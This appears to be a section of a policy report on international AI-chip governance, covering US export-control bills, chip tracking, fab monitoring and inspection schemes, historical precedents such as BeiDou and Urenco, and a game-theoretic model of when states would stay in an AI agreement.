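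As of 4 December 2026 the Act was not yet law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had passed it earlier in the year, and the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last of the lawmakers concerned to approve including it in the final version. Congress still had to pass that version, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the White House had not endorsed the Act.

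Nvidia has begun tracking some chips before the law requires it. On 30 November, it announced that it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can show US government auditors where its processors are. An industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier argued that tracking was untested and might not be feasible.

The final defence bill is also due to include two related measures:

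- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months.
- The Match Act would press US allies to restrict sales of chipmaking tools to China. An earlier draft banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China. The revised version lets them do so with US permission.

Chinese officials have mostly criticised these bills together, so their reaction to chip tracking is hard to isolate. In April 2026 the commerce ministry warned that the House committee's export-control bills could disrupt global supply chains, according to The Straits Times' *China says US export bills risk disrupting chip supply chains*. Beijing repeated the warning in July, when the Senate moved to add all three measures to the defence bill, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

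China's best-documented response is to the Match Act. TimesLIVE's *China criticises US chip equipment bill in run-up to Beijing talks* (2026) reports that Chinese officials summoned US diplomats to complain about the bill and invited American chip-industry representatives to the embassy in Washington. China also issued a decree that would let it put those who promote or carry out improper foreign measures on a "malicious entity list". Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that when the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips in November, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the rule economic coercion and promised "necessary steps".

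These responses threaten retaliation, but none announces a new fab. They also suggest Beijing worries more about losing tools than about chip tracking. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former US State Department adviser quoted by TimesLIVE, thinks Beijing knows its chipmakers are "extremely vulnerable" to export controls.

### Studies of firms and patents

*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) found that American suppliers cut ties with Chinese customers that came under US export controls, as the rules intended. The suppliers also became less likely to start doing business with Chinese companies that were not under controls, probably because they feared those companies would pass on restricted technology. Export controls can therefore give even companies they don't cover a reason to look for other suppliers.

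Lawfare cites Federal Reserve research that found Chinese companies turning to suppliers outside the United States, including Chinese ones, to fill the gaps left by export controls on chips. The same research estimated that the controls had reduced the market value of American companies by more than $150 billion. The change in suppliers is good evidence that controls affect whom companies buy from, but weaker evidence that they push China to build its own fabs, because a Chinese company that switches to a Japanese supplier has not made China more independent.

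Companies in other countries can also respond to the controls. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites CSIS work on "design-out", in which companies remove American components so that US rules no longer apply to their products, and "design-around", in which they develop alternatives to restricted technology. Companies could respond to a chip with a US-controlled lock in either way.

Patent data complicate the argument that restrictions stimulate innovation. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares patent filings before and after US restrictions, in restricted and unrestricted fields, and across countries (a triple-difference design). American applications in China fell by 12% to 40% in restricted fields relative to unrestricted ones. Chinese companies also filed fewer patents abroad. The study suggests that the shrinking US market reduced their incentive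 to innovate. But a company that turns to its home market has less reason to patent its inventions abroad, even if it invents just as much.

*The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026), a larger project, traces 6.7 million patents that Chinese inventors filed at home to their probable scientific origins. It matches phrases in the patents with phrases in research papers from each country. Earlier researchers often used only Chinese patents that were also filed in the United States, about 1% of the total. The method can trace the origin of ideas, but a country that relies less on American science may still need Dutch lithography machines.

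None of these studies measures fab capacity, so none can test the claim directly.

### Models in which strict controls backfire

Ansari summarises a game-theoretic model of export controls that Jiho Yoon and colleagues published in 2026. In the model, overly strict controls can backfire by speeding up innovation in the rival country, while overly lenient ones let the rival keep evading them. The most effective controls lie in between, with calibrated enforcement and manageable compliance costs for the regulated companies.

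Strict hardware controls might backfire if they push a state's losses above the extra cost of building its own chip industry. In an invented and much simplified example, an independent industry would cost a state $200 billion more than importing chips. If a mild control costs the state $100 billion, it accepts the loss and ends up with fewer chips. If a strict control costs it $400 billion, building the industry becomes worthwhile. The strict control hurts the state more at first, but the state ends up with fabs it would not have built under the mild one.

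Other models emphasise different responses. *The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China's Head* uses a Stackelberg game, in which one side moves first and the other chooses its best response, to explain how the United States could exploit its lead in chips to force costly choices on China. In *Export Controls Game*, Yea models a contest in which both governments use export controls to balance security against economic interests, and China responds by restricting raw materials. A state that can retaliate in this way may be able to get a control lifted without building a replacement industry.

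In these models, a control can backfire or succeed, but how strict it must be to change a state's plans still has to be measured. Controls may have been strict enough to change China's plans years ago. If China is already building fabs as fast as its supply of tools and engineers allows, a new chip lock would give it another reason to build them but would not increase the number it builds. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* makes a similar point about more efficient algorithms, which AI developers already have very strong reasons to want.

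### The case that controls slowed China

Supporters of export controls argue that China would have sought self-reliance anyway and that restrictions on tools have made it harder to achieve. FDD (2025), a think tank that favours strict controls, says the US government designed the controls to slow China's progress, not to stop it. It also says Chinese technology founders have named the controls as their main obstacle, rather than a lack of money or engineers.

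The state of China's fabs supports this view. SMIC ordered an EUV machine in 2018, but the Dutch government never let ASML deliver it. With EUV machines, SMIC would presumably have made more and better chips for the same investment than it does with its older machines, so b in the formula above has been large.

ITIF (2025), a think tank that receives funding from technology companies, reaches the opposite conclusion about chip sales. It argues that cutting American companies off from the Chinese market gives Chinese companies a stronger incentive to replace them and more customers to sell to. Huawei's growth fits this argument. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but notes that the controls did not stop DeepSeek from releasing a high-performing model or Huawei from launching an advanced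 phone in 2023.

Both sides can be right if restrictions on chips and restrictions on tools have opposite effects. Chip restrictions create customers for domestic producers, while tool restrictions limit how much those producers can make.

The Soviet Union shows that a strong motive to build an independent chip industry may not be enough. Western governments restricted its access to advanced technology for decades, yet a 1986 CIA report estimated that Soviet chipmaking was eight to nine years behind the American industry, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2025). The CIA thought export controls were only "possibly" a cause and put more of the blame on Soviet production and management. The Soviet Union had narrowed the gap partly by importing Western technology. China's prospects are better because it has far more commercial customers and engineers.

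### GPS, Galileo and BeiDou

States did replace a foreign technology in satellite navigation. The US military runs the Global Positioning System (GPS), which anyone can use for free. Until May 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, and it can still deny the signal in a particular region.

China approved its own satellite navigation system, BeiDou, in 1994 and completed a global network of 30 satellites in 2020. A retired Chinese officer has said that China lost track of missiles it fired during the 1996 Taiwan Strait crisis because the United States interrupted the GPS signal. No one has confirmed this account. As with chips, the effort to build a substitute began before the best-known provocation, in this case by two years.

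The European Union committed to its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, in 2002 and began offering services in 2016. The United States had opposed the project, partly because it feared the new signals would interfere with military ones. European countries were American allies with free access to GPS, and the United States had never cut them off, but their leaders did not want transport and other essential services to depend on a foreign military. They also wanted an industry of their own. Galileo therefore suggests that dependence can be enough to make a state build a substitute, even without a hostile act by the supplier.

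China also joined the Galileo project in 2003 and agreed to contribute €200 million. But European governments kept it out of the most sensitive parts, and China went on to expand BeiDou. A share in a joint system evidently did not satisfy China while others made the important decisions.

Foreign chips are harder for a state to replace than a foreign navigation signal. A chip producer has to make every accelerator separately and keep improving its process to stay competitive. About 30 navigation satellites can serve every user in the world at no extra cost per user, and the system stays useful for many years once it is accurate enough. Even with these advantages, BeiDou took 26 years from approval to completion and Galileo took 14 years to begin service.

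A state with its own fabs could keep importing governed chips, so an estimate of its exit cost based on those imports would be too high. Similarly, China can use GPS every day and still lose little if the signal disappears, because most phones now combine signals from several systems.

### Fabs that states build for other reasons

The United States is building fabs even though no foreign government has imposed hardware controls on its chips. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in subsidies for chip manufacturing and a 25% tax credit for new plants. *The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China's Head* traces the manufacturing part of the law to TSMC's original $12 billion plan for Arizona, which was meant to secure a supply of advanced chips.

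The main security motive was the concentration of advanced chipmaking in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. A blockade or invasion could cut off most of the world's supply of accelerators. Lawmakers also remembered the chip shortage that had halted car factories from 2020, and they wanted manufacturing jobs and an industry that could compete with China's. The Trump administration's threats of tariffs on imported chips have since given companies another reason to build in the United States. Japan and the European Union have subsidised fabs for similar reasons.

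Because states may also build fabs as insurance against a war over Taiwan, it is harder to attribute any particular fab to a hardware control. If a state opened a fab five years after joining an agreement, the risk of war might explain it just as well. Nor can an agreement keep exit costs high merely by not provoking states to build fabs, since a fab built as insurance would still shorten the replacement time of a state that left.

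### One-sided control and a lock that both sides accept

A state should have less reason to build its own fabs if it has accepted a lock on its chips than if a supplier has one-sided control over them. Under the accepted lock, it can keep its chips by following the agreed rules, while under one-sided control it could lose them in a dispute over something else.

A fab works partly as insurance, and its value depends on how likely the state thinks it is to lose its imported chips. Suppose, with invented numbers, that losing them would cost a state $100 billion:

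| | Yearly chance of losing the chips | What a replacement is worth as insurance |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided control by a supplier | 10% | $10 billion a year |
| Accepted lock, for a state that intends to stay | 1% | $1 billion a year |
| Accepted lock, for a state that sees a 3% yearly chance of wanting to leave | 4% | $4 billion a year |

A state that accepts a hardware lock loses most of its fear of the supplier, but it still wants to keep its options open. If it might want to leave the agreement, it still has a reason to build its own fabs, and a high exit cost strengthens that reason.

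Chip sales are a second reason to expect a difference. Export controls remove foreign competitors from a market, so domestic chipmakers can sell inferior products. Under an agreement, imported chips governed by it would compete with those products and leave domestic chipmakers less income for new fabs. Beijing could still order its companies to buy Chinese chips, as it did in 2025, but those companies would have to give up better imports.

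Governments also object to one-sided control on grounds of sovereignty. Ansari expects chip-importing states to resist remote disablement because it would put critical infrastructure under the control of a few producers, above all the United States. He notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency works with the consent of its member states and cannot remotely switch off a nuclear plant. CSIS suggested that countries facing limits under the January 2025 US export rule might jointly develop their own AI technology, which would not rival that of the United States but would give them some independence. Sharing the keys would partly answer this objection, but only if every major member had a real say.

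An accepted lock is also less likely to push a state to build its own fabs if export controls already cut it off from advanced chips than if it can buy them freely. Without an agreement, China would probably remain cut off. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield expects US export controls to continue for the foreseeable future because both parties support them.

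An agreement may come too late to change China's plans. China's fabs, toolmakers and chip designers now have customers, employees and political supporters, and when the United States allowed sales of H20 chips again in July 2025, Beijing discouraged companies from buying them. Ansari estimates that chipmaking will remain concentrated enough for hardware governance until sometime between 2032 and 2036. He also estimates that the most important mechanisms would take six to eight years or more, so they would arrive in 2032 at the earliest. If one-sided tracking led other states to build fabs even a year or two sooner, a lock that states accept might not be ready in time.

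### Evidence that is missing

No state has ever accepted a lock on its accelerators, so the expected advantage of accepted locks over one-sided control is based on reasoning and comparisons with other technologies.

Researchers studying China would need to separate the effects of chip restrictions from those of tool restrictions, because the United States tightened both in October 2022. They could compare Chinese investment in advanced processes with investment in older ones, which US controls affect much less. But the controls may have shifted money from advanced fabs to older ones, which would distort the comparison. Records of why officials approved particular fabs would help more, though Beijing is unlikely to release them.

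Nvidia's new tracking requirement may provide better data because it applies to only some cloud companies outside the United States. If tracked companies began to buy more Chinese or other non-American accelerators than similar untracked companies, that would be the first direct evidence that a hardware mechanism drives customers away. An effect on purchases could appear within a year or two. Any effect on fabs would take several years longer, because a supplier would first have to win enough of those customers to justify building one.

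## Can an agreement bring the fabs themselves under control?

Domestic fabs let a state replace the chips it loses, so an agreement could try to govern fabs as well as chips. Inspectors could monitor what the fabs produce, or states that make chipmaking tools could keep fabs from spreading to more countries. Rival blocs could also divide production so that none of them could finish a chip alone, or states could own fabs jointly.

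Most existing proposals focus on counting chips. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six would track chip production, but only three include fab inspections and only two would cap production.

### Monitored production

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a technical body would coordinate monitoring of logic and memory fabrication, testing, packaging and assembly. Inspectors would track each new AI chip until it reached a declared data centre. A plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips, so a government that kept them out would lose the plant's legal supply of AI chips. The same production lines also make phone chips, but inspectors could recognise AI chips by their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices.

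The treaty's executive council, initially the United States and China, could also cap yearly production of AI chips. The cap would let states replace ageing chips and expand modestly but keep them from building up capacity for a quick breakout after withdrawal.

A cap raises the exit cost only if capacity shrinks along with output. Suppose a cap holds State C, the established producer in the invented example, to 100,000 chips a year. If its fabs could still make 1 million a year, it could return to that rate after leaving and have about 4.1 million chips five years later. If its capacity had also fallen to 100,000 a year, it would have about 410,000. Companies would probably switch idle logic fabs to phone chips, which would preserve most of the logic capacity. HBM and its packaging have fewer other uses, so a cap would probably reduce their capacity more.

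The United States and China would both give up a lot of control under this draft. Read literally, its consensus rule for transfers of chipmaking equipment applies even within one country, so an American toolmaker would need China's consent to equip a fab in Arizona, and a Chinese toolmaker would need American consent for one in Shanghai. Either government might refuse to sign for that reason alone.

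*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests that inspectors could check a fab's declared output by putting instruments on the machines or their power supply, looking for undeclared purchases of materials, and monitoring what leaves the site. To find hidden production lines at a known fab, inspectors could compare the building with its declared design.

These methods have precedents in arms control. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American and Soviet inspectors could watch the gates of designated missile plants for 13 years. They could weigh, and sometimes x-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. Chips are much easier to carry than missiles, so fab inspectors would also need to count wafers inside the plant.

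Inspectors could check chip designs as well as quantities. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests allowing fabs to make only authorised chips. These might be chips that run finished models well but train new ones poorly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that such chips would take one to four years to develop. A state that left the agreement with only these chips could not immediately use them for a large training run, but it would still have its fabs and could switch them to a design better suited to training.

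Fab owners would worry that inspectors might steal their manufacturing methods. Governments had similar worries about uranium enrichment, but they accepted inspectors and cameras near sensitive centrifuges, with precautions. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, the International Atomic Energy Agency reports no substantiated case of its inspectors disclosing confidential information. States without nuclear weapons also feared that inspections would disadvantage their industries, and nuclear-weapon states eased this concern by offering their own commercial plants for inspection. The United States and China might have to make a similar offer before Taiwan or South Korea would admit inspectors.

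### Registered tools and random testing

Aarne and Petrie propose a registry of fabs and of some types of chipmaking equipment. Inspectors would visit fabs at random to check that none were making unregistered AI chips. They would also check that each registered machine was still on its declared production line, because a missing machine could be a sign of a hidden fab.

The rules would be stricter at plants that make the security processors for governed chips. Each major bloc would have a representative there at all times, and cameras would record the work. Finished processors would go to randomly chosen testing facilities, so a manufacturer could not send altered ones to a facility it had compromised.

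Inspectors would then test a small sample of the finished devices thoroughly, for example 1 in 1,000. Some tests would include detailed images of the chip to compare with the approved design. If a batch contains n altered devices and inspectors test a fraction p of all devices, the probability that they test at least one altered device is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Each altered device escapes the test with probability 1 − p, so all n escape with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.001 and n is 1,000, they all escape about 37% of the time, and inspectors catch at least one the other 63%. Aarne and Petrie also give 63%, but they mislabel the formula in a footnote as the probability that inspectors sample none of the altered devices.

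| Altered devices | Chance of testing at least one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% |

Random testing would therefore almost certainly catch a state that altered 100,000 chips for a forbidden training run, but a state that altered only 100 would have a good chance of escaping detection. Aarne and Petrie warn that even one compromised device might be enough to extract a powerful model. Inspectors would have to test about 3% of all devices to have a 95% chance of catching a batch of 100.

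The calculation assumes that a test always reveals the alteration. Aarne and Petrie suggest doing the most expensive imaging on only some of the sampled devices. If only imaging could reveal the change, and inspectors imaged one in ten of the sampled devices, the chance of catching 1,000 altered devices would fall to about 10%. However, testing would be the last of several protections. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a paper from the University of Oxford, also finds that no single technique is sufficient. It recommends layers of protection, with the strictest checks on the most critical chips, and verification by neutral organisations.

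Testing helps preserve the exit cost of a switch-off by making it harder for a state to acquire governed chips with faulty locks, but it doesn't limit the ungoverned chips the state can make after it leaves the agreement.

### What happens when inspectors leave

A state that withdraws can expel the inspectors. North Korea did so in December 2002, less than two weeks before it announced it was leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. The expulsion alerted other governments but did not stop the programme. Monitoring fabs would likewise give other states warning but would not limit production after withdrawal, because a fab would keep running without inspectors.

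That warning could still be valuable. Switching a producer's lines takes five to nine months, and without inspectors it could do much of that work before announcing its withdrawal. Inspectors in the fab would force it to risk discovery or wait until they had gone, so other states would have most of those months to respond.

To limit production after the inspectors leave, an agreement would have to change what the fab can do. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* includes fab shutdowns that other states could verify through satellite images and electricity use. If a fab was only switched off, its owner could restart it, but a dismantled fab would have to be rebuilt. Scher and colleagues consider banning production of new AI chips if monitoring proves infeasible, but they prefer monitored production because new chips would bring large benefits.

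The tools could also contain a lock. Aarne and Petrie suggest that machines making security processors could be locked to the approved design, and that a representative of the international body would have to authorise any other design. An agreement could extend this to the lithography machines in accelerator fabs. A withdrawing state would then lose the use of its tools, much as it would lose the use of its chips in a switch-off.

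Some remote control over tools may already exist. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely disable the EUV machines it had supplied to TSMC. But a tool lock would raise the same dispute over who holds the keys, and a withdrawing state's engineers would have plenty of time to try to defeat it. China would also have to put locks on the tools it makes itself.

### Keeping the supply chain concentrated

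Barnett thinks governments should preserve today's concentrated supply chain, because inspectors have fewer places to monitor when there are only a few fabs and suppliers. He therefore recommends export controls on chipmaking equipment. At a minimum, he would let the equipment spread only to countries likely to comply with a future verification regime.

Governments can do this before any agreement exists, which matters because fabs are hard to remove once they have spread. Barnett classifies losing the ability to track new chip production as hard to reverse. He considers a state's refusal to accept verification easier to reverse, since leaders may change their minds if they come to see AI as more dangerous.

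Countries without fabs would give up the chance to become producers, and toolmakers would give up some sales. This would keep exit costs high for importers and reduce the number of suppliers they could turn to after leaving.

The policy does much less to bind states that already have fabs. It may make them more powerful, because more countries would depend on them. The agreement would then rely on a few producers staying in, and importers would have more reason to complain that the rules favoured those producers.

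Leading states also want domestic fabs as insurance against a war over Taiwan. Each might accept concentration in principle but expect the fabs to be on its own territory. China would probably see the policy as an extension of the export controls it already opposes.

A new process that makes AI chips without huge fabs could also weaken concentration, but Barnett thinks this is unlikely in the near term.

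### Dividing production between rival blocs

Under Aarne and Petrie's idea of distributing the supply chain, one bloc might, for example, make the processors and the other the memory. Each would give up the ability to produce complete accelerators alone.

This could substantially raise a producer's exit cost. Suppose State C has no stocks and no memory production, needs three years to build that production, and finishes no accelerators in the meantime. Five years after leaving, it would have about 1.95 million chips, compared with 4.1 million if it had made its own memory from the start. It would have the 100,000 chips it needed for a forbidden training run after a little over three years, instead of about seven months.

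Aarne and Petrie describe another way to share production, in which each bloc supplies part of the security system in every device. Two security processors, one from each bloc, would check the same operations, and the device would lock if their outputs did not match. Each bloc might also add its own protective enclosure around the chip, one inside the other. Each bloc could then trust the device without trusting its rival's components. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this duplication might raise the cost of the security system from 5% to 10% of the cost of the device.

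Sharing the security system would make governed chips more trustworthy, but a state that left the agreement could build accelerators without it. To raise a producer's exit cost, the blocs would have to divide something that an accelerator needs to compute, such as its processor or memory.

The current supply chain would be hard to divide evenly. The United States and its allies would have to give up an important manufacturing step and depend on China for it, while China would have to stop trying to fill its own gaps. Either side might also fear that the other would withhold its part during an unrelated dispute.

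A state could undermine the division by secretly learning to make the missing part, so an agreement would probably need to restrict manufacturing research. Scher and colleagues include advances in AI chip fabrication among the research that their treaty would restrict. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests working with chip-design software companies and foundries, and taking finished chips apart to check for forbidden improvements. A laboratory developing a missing process might still be harder to find than a fab, because it would not need to produce chips in volume. The blocs would also need to limit stocks of each other's components, since a large stock would delay the effect of a cut-off.

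### Jointly owned production

States could instead put advanced fabs under joint ownership. The closest precedent is Urenco, a company that enriches uranium for nuclear power stations. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in 1970 to develop enrichment centrifuges together. Enrichment can also produce weapons material, so the three governments oversee the company jointly.

Urenco shows that states can share a sensitive industry for decades. The Netherlands and Germany have not built nuclear weapons, and Britain already had them when the project began. But the three countries were military allies, and the Netherlands and West Germany had American protection. Their cooperation is weak evidence that the United States and China could run a fab together.

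Joint ownership also failed to keep the technology secret. In the 1970s, Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor to the project, copied centrifuge designs and took them to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons programme. A leading chipmaking state might fear a similar loss if a rival's engineers worked in its most advanced fabs. When Urenco's partners later supplied centrifuges to plants in the United States and France, they partly solved this problem by letting the operators use the machines without access to the information needed to copy them.

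The effect on exit costs would depend on where the joint fabs were. Britain, the Netherlands and Germany each have an enrichment plant on their own territory. Centrifuges can run for decades with little maintenance, so a country that seized its plant could probably keep enriching uranium for a long time. A seized fab would be less useful without outside supplies and engineers.

A partner that owns a share of a joint plant but doesn't host one can still be cut off from supply. In the 1970s Iran bought an indirect 10% share in Eurodif, an enrichment company with its plant in France. After the Iranian revolution, Iran and France fell into a long dispute, and Iran never received enriched uranium from the plant. The United States and China would therefore probably both insist on hosting joint fabs. That would make each safer from a supply cut-off but would also give each a fab to seize if it left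 the agreement.

The partners could reduce this problem by putting different manufacturing steps in different countries, or by building the fabs in a third country that neither side controlled. That country would then gain considerable power over both partners.

The IAEA's emergency fuel bank in Kazakhstan is a more modest form of sharing. It holds up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, about enough to fill one large reactor. The bank is meant to reduce the need for national enrichment plants, but states can use it without giving up enrichment. Iran continued its own programme after the bank opened in 2017. A similar guarantee of chip supply would probably do little to bind states that already had fabs.

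### Finding undeclared fabs

Monitoring known fabs would be much less useful if a state could secretly build another. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* proposes three main ways to find one. Intelligence agencies could use satellites to look for construction, investigators could examine suppliers' sales of machines and materials, and inspectors could visit suspicious undeclared sites.

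Koopmanschap and Barten expect covert fabs for frontier AI chips to remain infeasible in the coming years. They are less confident about the longer term, because better algorithms might make a smaller, simpler fab sufficient for a violation. Even then, they expect such a fab to be easier to find than a secret data centre with enough chips for the same violation. They recommend tracking chipmaking equipment as an additional safeguard. They assess technical feasibility but do not settle how the United States and China would check each other's work.

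Experience with nuclear inspections suggests that routine visits to known sites would not be enough. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* found no case of a state attempting to divert a significant quantity of material from a nuclear facility under comprehensive IAEA safeguards. But several states built secret facilities elsewhere. The IAEA has investigated such facilities in four countries, and its routine procedures were not the main way it found any of them. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it had exceptional powers after the 1991 Gulf War.

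Iraq hid part of its weapons programme in buildings next to sites the IAEA was already inspecting. Governments responded with additional agreements that let inspectors visit many more places, but some states have never accepted them. An agreement on fabs would therefore be stronger if it gave inspectors this authority from the start.

Supplier records should be more useful for finding fabs than they were for finding nuclear facilities, because few companies make advanced chipmaking tools. The records would become less reliable if China developed a complete set of its own tools and did not let inspectors see its toolmakers' records.

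A state with large declared fabs may not need a secret one, since it can expel the inspectors and use the fabs it has. A secret fab would mainly help a state that wanted replacement chips ready before anyone knew it was leaving the agreement.

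## What still holds a state that can make its own chips?

A state that can replace its chips may still stay in an agreement, because leaving would restart a race that it could lose or that could end in disaster. Aarne and Petrie built a game-theoretic model to estimate when those risks are enough to keep a state in. The model does not include chips or fabs, but fabs affect one of its inputs, the leaver's chance of winning the race.

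### The stability model

Two major states or blocs have joined an agreement, and each can either keep to it or secretly violate it. Once one side detects a violation, it abandons the agreement too, and both race to build more powerful AI. The model uses four quantities:

- U(C) is what a state gains if both sides keep to the agreement. Aarne and Petrie set it to 1 and measure the other values against it.
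- U(W) is the value of winning the race, which means gaining a decisive technological lead without a catastrophe.
- P(doom) is the probability that an unrestricted race ends in catastrophe for both sides, such as a great-power war or loss of control over AI.
- P(W|D) is the probability that the first side to defect wins the race, if no catastrophe happens.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. The first defector avoids catastrophe with probability 1 − P(doom) and then wins with probability P(W|D), so staying is better when:

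U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

Rearranging this gives the highest chance of winning at which a state should still stay:

P(W|D) < 1 ÷ [U(W) × (1 − P(doom))]

In the main example, U(W) is 1.5 and P(doom) is 0.1, so the threshold is 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9), or 0.74. A state would need almost three-to-one odds of winning for leaving to be worthwhile. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise. A state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount might value victory at 2 to 10, while one that mainly wanted to keep what it had would value it near 1. They base the 10% for P(doom) partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate for outcomes as bad as human extinction was at least 5%. They use a higher figure because the survey allowed for international cooperation and probably missed smaller catastrophes.

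The threshold depends heavily on how much a state values winning:

| Value of winning, U(W) | P(doom) of 5% | P(doom) of 10% | P(doom) of one third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

At a U(W) of 2 and a P(doom) of 10%, a small head start would make leaving worthwhile. Where the threshold chance of winning is below 0.5, a state would prefer even an equal race to the agreement.

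If P(doom) is high enough, leaving an agreement is never worthwhile, however likely the state is to win. Aarne and Petrie give this threshold as 1 ÷ U(W), where U(W) is the value of winning, but their own inequality implies 1 − 1 ÷ U(W). The two formulas agree only when U(W) is 2. At higher values, theirs sets the threshold too low and makes agreements look more stable than they are. If U(W) is 4, for example, the correct threshold is 75%, not 25%.

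### Testing the assumptions

Treating defeat as no better than catastrophe makes leaving look worse than it is. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. If losing the race is worth 0.5, half as much as the agreement, and the other values from the main example stay the same, the threshold falls from 0.74 to 0.61. If the value of winning also rises to 2, the threshold falls to 0.41, and a state would choose to race even without a head start.

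The two sides may also start from unequal positions. With U(W) still at 1.5, a state that expected an 80% chance of winning would stay only if it put P(doom) at about 17% or more. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the weaker side could offer concessions to make the agreement more valuable to the leader. If these raised the leader's value of staying from 1 to 1.2, it would leave only if its chance of winning exceeded 89%, up from 74%.

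The model also assumes that the defector acts in secret. A state that announces its withdrawal loses the advantage of surprise, so its chance of winning should be lower. A producer is more dangerous if it prepares in secret and announces its withdrawal when its ungoverned chips are nearly ready.

The 0.74 threshold applies only if a state is sure its rival will stay. The game is a stag hunt, in which both players do best by cooperating but each would rather defect if it expects the other to. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* makes the related point that weak verification gives states a reason to defect before others do. To extend the model, suppose each side has an even chance of winning if both defect at once. If the first defector has a 60% chance of winning, a state should stay unless it thinks its rival is more than 58% likely to defect. If the first defector's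 chance is 70%, that figure drops to 17%. An agreement can therefore collapse through mistrust even when both sides would prefer to keep it.

### How fabs change the chance of winning

Aarne and Petrie do not distinguish importers from producers. The following table separates them using invented values of P(W|D), with P(doom) kept at 10%. A state should leave if the expected value is above 1.

| State that leaves | P(W\|D) | Expected value if winning is worth 1.5 | If winning is worth 2 |
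|---|---|---|---|
| Importer whose chips stop working | 5% | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Producer with small fabs | 40% | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Producer with large fabs | 60% | 0.81 | 1.08 |
| Producer with large fabs and a secret head start | 80% | 1.08 | 1.44 |

Leaving would make sense for the importer only if it valued victory at more than 22 times the agreement. A modest change in the value of winning would reverse the decision for the producer with large fabs.

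A state with enough fabs to replace its chips can still have a poor chance of winning an AI race. China could replace its foreign chips within a few years, but Huawei's 2026 output has only about 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's. If China left the agreement and the United States responded by racing, China's chance of winning might be well below half. In that case, the size of the US chip supply would deter China from leaving more than the loss of its own chips would. This applies only to a state that would leave in order to win the race.

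### Why verification may hold producers better than a ruleset

Aarne and Petrie prefer verification-based agreements because they keep P(W|D), the first defector's chance of winning, close to 0.5. The other members can respond to a violation at once with all their existing chips. This threat works against a chip producer as well as an importer, because it doesn't depend on the departing state losing any chips.

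Under a ruleset, P(W|D) could be much higher for a state that had secretly found a way around the locks. The greatest danger is a software flaw, which might quickly unlock a very large number of chips.

A producer could gain a similar advantage by making ungoverned chips, without breaking any lock. If changes to the rules needed every member's signature, it could also block an update that would free its rivals' chips. Aarne and Petrie raise this danger for a state that has secretly found a vulnerability, but it seems just as relevant to a producer that leaves the agreement. A ruleset would therefore need to let the remaining members change the rules without the departing state's signature.

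A verification-based agreement would be more dangerous than a ruleset if it collapsed, because all members would have large numbers of unrestricted chips ready for a sudden race. Aarne and Petrie call this a "compute overhang". In their model, this extra danger makes the agreement more stable by making it less attractive to leave. Suppose the first defector would have a 55% chance of winning and a 20% chance of catastrophe under verification, but 75% and 10% under a ruleset. With U(W) at 1.5, leaving is worth 0.66 under verification and 1.01 under the ruleset.

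Aarne and Petrie think a ruleset would be more stable in one situation, where a state could gain a decisive advantage, or do catastrophic damage, before the others reacted. Quick detection would then no longer deter it. With near-real-time verification, however, the state might have only hours to act, and they do not consider it very plausible at present that it could succeed in that time.

### Warning time

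Other members can use a warning only if they have time to act on it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the follower secretly resumes development, the leader keeps its lead only if:

time to detect the violation + time to respond < time the follower needs to catch up

In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Most of the follower's earlier progress came from knowledge that spread from the leader, and it has less left to learn this way as it gets closer.

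This warning time shrinks even if both countries obey the agreement, because they keep adding computing power during the pause. A secret effort that began after one year would catch up in 8.6 months, and one that began after two years would catch up in 5.7 months. Inspectors who needed ten months to notice a violation would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

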